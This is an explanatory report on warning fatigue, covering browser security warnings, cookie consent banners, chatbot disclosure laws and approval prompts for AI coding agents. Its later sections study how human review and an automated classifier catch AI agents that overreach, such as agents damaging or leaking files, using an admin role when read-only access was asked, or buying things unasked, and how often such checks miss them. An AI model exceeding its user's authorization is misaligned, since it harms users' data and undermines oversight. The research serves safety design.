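Some certificate warnings give users no way to proceed. A site can use a standard called HTTP Strict Transport Security to tell browsers to load it only over a valid encrypted connection, and the browser then blocks access if the certificate fails. Browsers can also carry a built-in list of such sites. In the 2013 data, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's could not be bypassed.

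This standard lets a site's owner decide in advance that no visitor should take the risk. The owner is in a good position to judge, because a bank, unlike its visitors, knows that it keeps its certificates in order. The owner also loses business if the block is a mistake. Visitors have no close equivalent to a doctor's knowledge of an unusual patient, so a hard stop is easier to justify for a bank's website than for most drug combinations.

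Chrome doesn't use hard stops for malware, even though its malware warnings are nearly always correct. Almuhimedi and colleagues give two reasons. A determined user might turn off Safe Browsing to reach the site and have no protection afterwards, or might open the site in another browser that gives no warning. Both reasons apply to any hard stop that people can get around by switching tools.

### Asking users why they proceeded

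Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, depending on the situation. Malkin and Egelman found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that designers would have to correct many smaller misunderstandings.

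This is evidence against blaming most overrides on fatigue, but it doesn't rule out habituation. The brain scans described earlier showed a loss of attention that people may not notice in themselves, and someone who clicks out of habit can still give a plausible reason when asked.

Recent figures on what people do when they see a warning are scarce. After Chrome adopted the one-week policy in September 2015, Weinberger and Felt recorded 71.8% adherence across 9.3 million certificate warnings, which appears to be the newest published rate for Chrome. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) reports that a redesign of Firefox's error pages reduced the share of people who said they would try to ignore the warning by 22% to 50%. These are stated intentions from a paid survey, and they call for caution because the survey and laboratory results in 2009 differed.

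### Were the users who proceeded wrong?

Telemetry can't show whether someone was right to override a certificate warning. To protect privacy, the browsers didn't report which site a person was visiting, and they couldn't identify real attacks anyway. The regret rate, which measures how often people who override a warning turn back the second time, is only a rough substitute. Someone who turns back may be distracted or may no longer need the site. And a certificate problem that lasts for weeks is probably a configuration error, so the original override may have been right.

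The adherence rate is also almost no guide to how people behave during attacks if attacks are rare. Suppose one certificate warning in 1,000 is caused by a real attack. The 20 million warnings that Google recorded in the first weeks after the redesign would then include about 20,000 attacks. Even if all the users under attack would have proceeded before the redesign and turned back after it, adherence would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the 25-point increase would come from people turning back from harmless sites about five million times.

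A person who turned back at a warning may not have stayed safe, because they could have opened the same page in another browser, which Chrome's records wouldn't show. The data also come only from people who agreed to share them, and people who see many warnings are counted many times.

Malware warnings are different because nearly all are true. At the rate Akhawe and Felt measured, Chrome users bypassed about 1.4 million of them in five weeks, and by the browser's standard almost all of those decisions were mistakes. The records don't show how many of those users' computers became infected.

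## Warnings and consent prompts required by law

The hospitals and browser makers described so far chose their own warnings. Google could test several versions of Chrome's certificate warning and keep the best one, and Johns Hopkins Bayview could switch off a whole class of drug alerts. When a law requires a warning, the company must keep showing it even if nobody benefits. A regulator can check whether the warning appeared far more easily than whether anyone understood it, so the company has most reason to make sure it appears.

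Some companies also make more money when people ignore the warning. A website that sells targeted advertising gains whenever a visitor agrees to tracking without thinking, whereas a software vendor that warns too much to avoid blame gains nothing when a doctor overrides an alert.

Europe's cookie banners are the largest example. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in, while others let advertisers track them across sites. Since 2009, EU law has required consent for any cookie that isn't strictly necessary for the service a visitor asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard by requiring consent to be a clear, freely given act for a specific purpose. A site that uses only necessary cookies doesn't have to ask for consent.

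Some visitors don't mind tracking, or like what it does for them, so the acceptance rate alone can't show whether consent banners work.

### Accepting out of habit

People had learned to click through consent requests well before the GDPR. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a typical consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed less often when the request was polite or when the button text made clear that they had a choice, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase agreement.

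Böhme and Köpsell explain the result by people's habit of accepting software licence agreements, the long legal texts that they must accept before they can install a program. The more a dialog resembled one of these, the more readily people accepted it. A polite request looked different, and some people then noticed that they could refuse. The evidence for habit is indirect, since it rests on how quickly people answered and whether they opened the help page. But it fits the later laboratory finding that habituation to one message can spread to another that looks similar. The people in the study had also chosen to install a privacy tool, so they presumably cared more than most about what they were agreeing to.

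### Where the buttons are

Websites can design their banners to exploit this habit. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling et al., 2019) examined 1,000 banners from popular European sites and found that 57% steered visitors towards agreeing, for example by highlighting the "accept" button or pre-ticking boxes.

Researchers tested different cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website over about four months. A banner in the bottom left corner drew a response from 37% of visitors, but a bar across the top drew one from only 3%. Ticking the boxes for each type of cookie in advance had an even larger effect. When the boxes were already ticked, 84% of the people who answered accepted everything, compared with two people out of 1,239 when the boxes were empty. Data from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to websites, showed the same pattern across about three million responses on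 2,000 sites, with 99% accepting when the boxes were ticked and 6% when they weren't.

Almost nobody's privacy preferences depend on whether a box starts out ticked, so most of these visitors evidently pressed whichever button would close the banner. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on the banner said they did so because it annoyed them, and 13 said they did so from habit. Very few visitors answered the survey, so these numbers are only suggestive.

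Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked how many sites obeyed the law. They collected consent banners supplied by five large vendors from 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. To meet their minimal standard, a site had to require some action to consent, make refusing everything take no more clicks than accepting everything, and leave every optional box unticked at the start. Only 11.8% of the sites passed. Half of the 680 had no "reject all" button, and about a third treated something like scrolling or simply visiting the page as consent.

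They also ran an experiment with 40 people in the United States, where real banners were less likely to interfere. A browser extension added consent pop-ups to the websites participants visited in their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Blocking the page made no difference to the answers people gave, but participants ignored the non-blocking pop-up more than three times as often. Only 17 of the 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies, the kind of specific consent the GDPR asks for.

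A larger American experiment found a smaller effect. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) followed 563 people for a week. Their browser extension replaced each site's banner with one of six designs and, when possible, passed the person's answer on to the site. The table gives their figures for ordinary browsing.

| Change to the banner | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | Utz and colleagues | 84% of those who answered accepted everything, against 0.2% with empty boxes |
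| "Reject all" moved off the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Consent rose by 22 to 23 points |
| "Reject all" moved off the first page | Farronato and colleagues | Acceptance rose by 5 points and rejection fell by 9 |
| "Accept all" moved off the first page | Farronato and colleagues | Acceptance fell by 43 points |
| "Accept all" listed first | Farronato and colleagues | Acceptance rose by 4 points |

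The two results for a hidden "reject all" button are less inconsistent than they look. Farronato and colleagues recorded responses in ordinary browsing, and only 14% were rejections when every option was visible, so there were few rejections for hiding the button to prevent. By contrast, Nouwens and colleagues' participants, most of them students, chose "reject all" about a third of the time.

Farronato and colleagues also found that when the banner's design favored neither choice, people accepted all cookies in 61% of responses and closed the banner without choosing in another 22%. About half of the participants believed that closing the banner meant refusing cookies, but most American websites treat closing it as acceptance.

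### Asking too often

If banners tire people out, those who see more of them should answer differently. Farronato and colleagues tested this by limiting half of their participants to one banner every ten minutes and the other half to one an hour. In an earlier draft, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), they report that the first group saw 76% more banners but made the same choices. People in both groups, though, became more likely to close banners as the week went on.

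This is some evidence that the number of banners alone doesn't cause fatigue, but the test was mild compared with the years of banners Europeans have seen. Participants saw banners on an average of 22 sites during the week, which implies roughly 16 sites in one group and 29 in the other.

Repeated requests take up people's time even if they don't change anyone's answer. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a banner. Farronato and colleagues calculated that if every website had one, this would use up about $4 worth of a person's time each week. They also estimated how much users would gain from various reforms, counting both the time and whether people got the outcome they wanted. The best banner design was worth about $0.60 a week more than current American practice. Letting people choose once in their browser was worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner with users who understood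 it. That is nearly the full value of the time spent on banners, so almost all of the benefit comes from no longer asking people on every site.

The estimate leaves out effects on other people, such as when one person's data lets a company guess things about someone else. It also treats an informed "accept" as good for the user. Someone who thinks tracking does more harm than users realize would rank the reforms differently, but would still have little reason to defend the repeated banners.

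### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed a similar change on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, one article would let visitors refuse with a single click and bar a site that had obtained consent from repeatedly asking for it. After a refusal, the site would have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. Another article, 88b, would have required websites, except those of media companies, to follow a machine-readable signal from the browser, so that people could state their preference once.

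The EU's member states, negotiating through the Council, removed Article 88b in June 2026. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*, attributes the removal to lobbying by Google and reports that 19 organizations want the article restored. The consumer group BEUC (2026) had called the signal one of the few parts of the package that would simplify anything for consumers. In IAB Europe's joint statement, *Digital Omnibus*, industry associations agreed that consent fatigue was a problem but argued that Article 88b wouldn't achieve its aims.

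The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Usercentrics, a company that sells consent software, the position keeps the single-click refusal but shortens the time a site must wait before asking again to four months. It would also let sites do more without asking, including measuring their own audience in aggregate. None of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council must agree on a text.

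The length of the wait matters because only visitors who refuse are asked again, so repeated requests favor acceptance. Suppose a visitor turns down each request with a probability of 90%, independently of earlier answers. With a six-month wait, a site can ask twice in a year and has a 19% chance of getting at least one "yes". With a four-month wait, it can ask three times, and the chance is 27%.

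### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several American states now require disclosure to users that a chatbot is an AI. New York's law on AI companions, which are chatbots built for an ongoing personal relationship, took effect in November 2025. At the start of an interaction, the operator must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required at most once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

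California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice only if a reasonable person might take the companion chatbot for a human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them.

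A notice is useful to someone who might be mistaken, such as a customer who thinks a person is answering their complaint. Most people who open a companion app already know that it's software. Someone in New York who talks to one for two hours every evening would never reach the three-hour reminder, but could see the opening notice 365 times a year. They might well come to ignore it, as many students did with unchanging warnings in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues. Unlike drug alerts, these notices don't require a decision, so researchers can't use an override rate to judge whether people still take them in.

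The more serious worry is that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that a lonely person who confides in a chatbot may feel worse when reminded that it isn't human. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that they also worry a reminder could make people reveal more. Some people may find it easier to confide in a machine, but what they tell it lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

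Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose every reminder, but they want research on when to send or withhold them and, as MSUToday (2026) reports, how to phrase them and whether they affect emotional dependence. By contrast, an opinion essay in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during a conversation instead of a single disclosure. The essay focuses on people in crisis and also recommends that chatbots stop echoing their delusions and direct them to human help.

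Neither side can cite a trial of the three-hour reminder. The two objections to reminders are that people stop noticing them and that they can upset people. Both are unlikely to be true of the same person, because a message someone has stopped noticing can't upset them much, but they could be true of different people. In that case, the reminder would have no effect on most users and would hurt a few who were already unhappy, and an average across all users could easily miss the harm.

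### The general case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue that such results are normal. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they examine laws that require one party to inform another before a decision, in fields such as lending, medicine and online contracts. They conclude that these laws rarely do what lawmakers intend.

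A disclosure improves a decision only if lawmakers choose the right information, the sender presents it clearly, and the recipient notices it, reads it, understands it and uses it well. If half of the people who reached each of the recipient's four steps completed it, only about 6% of recipients would decide better.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also distinguish two problems of quantity. A single disclosure can be too long to absorb, and even short ones accumulate until nobody can attend to them all. Cookie banners have both problems. On the sites where Nouwens and colleagues found descriptions of the companies receiving data, the text averaged 7,985 words, or 32 minutes of reading. Reading that much on each of the 53 sites that Farronato and colleagues' participants visited in a week would take 28 hours.

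The usual remedy is simpler wording, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers have tried for decades with little success, partly because the subjects are complicated. Simpler wording also doesn't reduce the number of disclosures. They think lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap, offends almost nobody and lets them respond to a scandal without banning anything. Each new disclosure requirement seems small on its own.

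### Disclosures that change the sender

A disclosure can work even if hardly anyone reads it, because the company may change its conduct to avoid having something bad to disclose. When the United States made food companies list trans fats on their labels from 2006, many changed their recipes, which helped even shoppers who never looked at a label. A few careful customers, journalists or competitors may be enough to make a company worry about what a disclosure will reveal.

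This works best if the disclosure reports something that the company can improve, in a form that lets people compare it with its rivals. A site with a cookie banner can improve by cutting back its tracking, and can then stop asking for consent. But the banners largely fail to help people compare sites, because most look much the same. The evidence on whether tracking has fallen is mixed. Utz and colleagues cite research in which the number of outside services on European websites barely changed after the GDPR. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 popular sites in which consent software reduced tracking, though 90% of the sites still used cookies that could identify individual visitors.

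The reminder that a chatbot isn't human fails the first condition, because a company can't make it untrue by changing its conduct. Other parts of the same laws are better suited to changing what companies do. Both states require operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and California makes them publish it. Few users will read the procedure, but a regulator or a bereaved family's lawyer can compare it with what the company did.

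Lawmakers may also want compliance for its own sake. A person has some claim to be asked before a company tracks them, even if they will probably click "accept", and regulators can enforce a duty to ask. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google because users needed an extra click to reach the option to refuse. Nouwens and colleagues point out that a handful of vendors supply most consent software, so instead of pursuing each site, regulators could correct thousands of banners by making those vendors offer only lawful settings.

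A company that can meet a legal duty by showing a prompt has an incentive to do only that. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 sites, 12% of which showed visitors the legally required banner but recorded consent before they had answered.

### What a change in the law can show

Researchers can't easily measure what a mandate achieves, because it usually starts for everyone on the same day. The share of popular European websites with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect, according to figures that Utz and colleagues cite. Given the timing, the law very likely caused most of this increase. But a count of notices can't show whether people made better choices, and other influences on privacy, such as browser settings and news coverage, were changing during the same months.

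Comparing places with and without the law should help, but only if the law does not affect the comparison group. Nouwens and colleagues describe research in which the GDPR affected European and American websites in the same way. In that case, the difference between the two groups would be about zero even if the law had a large effect on both.

Restaurant hygiene grades show another way such comparisons can mislead. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California, and this became a standard example of a disclosure that improves the conduct of the business making it. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that the result didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak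 in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades began. When it passed, illness also fell in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

Experiments like those of Utz and colleagues avoid these problems by assigning banner designs at random. But they only compare one banner with another, so a regulator can use them to decide which banner to require, but not to judge whether requiring banners was a good idea.

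The chatbot laws allow somewhat better comparisons because they don't treat everyone alike. California's three-hour reminder covers only known minors, so researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over it. In New York, they could check whether conversations end unusually often right after the three-hour mark. If they do, that would at least show that people notice the reminder. Both comparisons need the operators' records, and the first would fail if a company sent the same reminders to users of all ages for simplicity.

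## AI agents and advisers: approval prompts and built-in friction

A programming agent that asks before each action can interrupt its user dozens or hundreds of times a day, according to Anthropic, while a website's cookie banner interrupts a visitor once. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of these permission prompts. It had earlier reported a figure of 93%.

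A high approval rate, like a high override rate, is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refuse 3% must be refusing mostly harmless ones, perhaps because they want the work done another way.

Claude Code can also describe how it intends to do a task before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans. A plan covers the whole task in ordinary language and is easy to change because no work has been done yet, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command, often while the user is busy with something else. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many faults they catch, since users may have rejected a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea.

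Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

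These habits should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove routine requests and the users who least want to be asked from the count. The rate still rose from 93% to 97%, although Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Usage data can't show how many dangerous commands people approve, because nobody has labelled the commands. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

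Of 1,053 testers who were each asked to approve a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

People would have added almost nothing as a second check after the classifier. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so the classifier and testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

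The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects and a destructive command in a temporary test environment would destroy nothing that mattered to them. Some may have read the command and reasonably decided that it made no difference. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

The drop from 17% to 5% fits the laboratory evidence on habituation, but Anthropic didn't assign session lengths at random. Someone who approves everything quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one, and long sessions may have involved different work. So part of the drop could come from differences between the testers or their work.

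The experiment also measured only responses to dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, so the comparison is incomplete without knowing how many harmless commands each side refused. Anthropic reports a low false-alarm rate for the classifier, but that figure comes from a separate, earlier test. The company was choosing a new default setting and had an interest in the classifier doing well.

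These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. The testers' rate is also close to the 14% that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found with plain pop-ups. But it is a poor estimate of how often a developer would refuse a command that threatened their own company's database.

### How developers say they review requests

Developers report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of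 using an agent.

Most of these developers relax their attention more for some prompts than for others. In the survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This saves time, but it works only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent was running without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt was too uninformative for the user to judge. A prompt shows a command, but the user needs to know what will happen to their files. Some commands are long and hard to interpret, and others are short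 and look routine but run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help much.

Public reports can't establish how often approval prompts work, because people seldom write about mistakes they prevented. The harm in these reports can be serious. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that could not be fully repaired.

Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Software that learns from past clicks may start to approve requests like those the user accepted only because of fatigue or a deadline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, worry that if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents trained on those approvals may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans. The paper doesn't present a case in which this has happened.

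### Rules that people write for themselves

Someone who sets rules in advance can think about them calmly, without an agent waiting for an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect users better. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

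One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had screened the actions. It let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened actions first | Wrote their own rules |
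|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, mainly because most of their rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Every action in the private information category overreached, so "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions there, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had earlier said the assistant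 should never do.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. That can't fully explain the approvals, because the group also blocked fewer actions in total, even counting those its rules stopped automatically. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how protected they were.

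Participants with the screening model saw fewer and better prompts, but they blocked no more of the overreaching actions than people who saw all 18. Screening raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% (seven of 18) to 70% (seven of ten), and participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight. The session was short, so fatigue had little time to build up, and screening might help more over a working day.

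Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% allowed that call. Participants also had no real money or data at risk. Yan recruited some people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

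### Making people think before they accept advice

Other designs add friction to an AI's advice to reduce over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think about a problem for themselves. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

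The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it with something that tasted similar. The researchers used a simulated AI that picked the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures, so that they could control its mistakes. They analyzed the answers of 199 online workers. The table covers the first half of the task, finding the ingredient, and two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

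| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think reduced their over-reliance on the AI from 64% to 48%. This recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost by seeing wrong advice, but they would still have done better on those questions without the AI.

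Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, which implies that forced thinking made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, people forced to think answered roughly 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw only an explanation. If these rough figures hold, forced thinking improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that makes fewer mistakes, it would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were unusually serious.

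Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. The average ratings support this less strongly than the citation suggests. People found forced thinking more complex, but they didn't find the task harder, and their trust in the AI and wish to keep using it fell only slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. The pattern was clearer across individuals, where those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction could easily end up with one that encourages mistakes.

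The benefit also varied with how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, which the researchers measured. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it most, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, a rise that could be due to chance. Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI tool that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about what the plan assumed, a second had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

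The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Combining the two exercises appeared to give no extra benefit and may have done harm, so more friction isn't always better. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, which is another reason not to choose a design by how users rate it.

### AI that argues with its user

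An adviser that disagrees is a stronger form of friction. Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who has to argue against the prevailing view. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are saying, and it can damage their relations with colleagues. An AI system might argue the opposing view better and do less damage to working relationships.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model acted as devil's advocate for groups predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully, the challenge didn't derail their discussions, and their decisions improved under certain conditions. Researchers could check those predictions against a known answer. The 2026 paper applies the approach to design work, where several answers may be good, and has AI agents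 argue with novice designers over several turns. Improvement is harder to establish there because designers may change a proposal after an argument without making it better.

People may also enjoy an AI's advice without acting on it. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), which had a final sample of 572, people decided how much of a possible real-money lottery win to donate. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they donated. The advisers didn't have to object to anything, and there is no correct amount to give, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about warnings. It suggests that trials should measure decisions as well as opinions of the adviser.

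An AI that interrupts with a mistaken objection could do harm. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know, whether they had requested the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions but were correct only about a third as often as people without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

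When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalized wrong ones, people asked for and followed the AI's advice less. They were more accurate and more willing to admit ignorance, though still much less willing to admit it than people who had no AI. The experiment is a worst case, since real advice is often right. But an AI's objection is also advice, and some people will accept a false one. A false alarm therefore takes time to read and can also lead someone to abandon a good decision.

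### Fewer and weightier decisions

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often and about larger matters. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets an agent work without asking but holds back its changes. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, altered or deleted, and keeps or discards the changes. The system prompts the user in advance only about access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

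On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less from the user. Another 11 tasks had hidden side effects that damaged files. The agent detected and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and they stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject.

Those three cases depend on a person reading the final list. A list of actual changes is more informative than a series of commands, but people can skim it too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Holding changes back also works better for files than for emails or payments, which take effect as soon as they are sent.

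Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving approvals for decisions that need human judgement and grouping related actions for review. They also want reviewers to record their own view before seeing the AI's, take enforced breaks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Doing the work themselves addresses what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when needed. A person who sees only the rare, difficult cases may judge them worse than someone who handles routine ones every day.

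Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. Planted errors would measure attention directly, which an approval rate can't do. They would also give reviewers a reason to read when real dangers are so rare that refusing is almost never right. But each planted error uses up some of the attention it is meant to protect, and employers could use the results to judge their staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk of surveillance. They argue for these measures but don't test them.

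### An automated check in place of the prompt

The other remedy is to stop asking the person about most actions. Claude Code's auto mode automatically allows actions that only read files, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can review later. Riskier actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier assesses what the command would actually do and then whether the user authorized it.

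In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy something up hasn't agreed to every possible deletion.

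If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would flag about five, and roughly one in six flagged commands would be dangerous. A person reviewing only the flagged commands would have far more reason to read each one than a person reviewing all 1,000. Auto mode usually doesn't send flagged commands to a person, because after a block the agent tends to look for a safer route and only sometimes asks the user. Yan's results also suggest that better prompts may not make reviewers stricter.

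Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, people using it also completed about 25% more code changes. Neither comparison was randomized, and people who chose auto mode may have had different work or more experience with agents.

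The automated check clearly takes less of the user's time, and there is fairly strong evidence that it catches more dangerous commands than a typical reviewer does. But Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who inspects every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps for several plans.

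### When the instruction itself is wrong

The classifier is good at catching mismatches between what the user asked for and what the agent does. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the classifier stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. If the user's own instruction is the mistake, an agent that follows it creates no mismatch for the classifier to catch.

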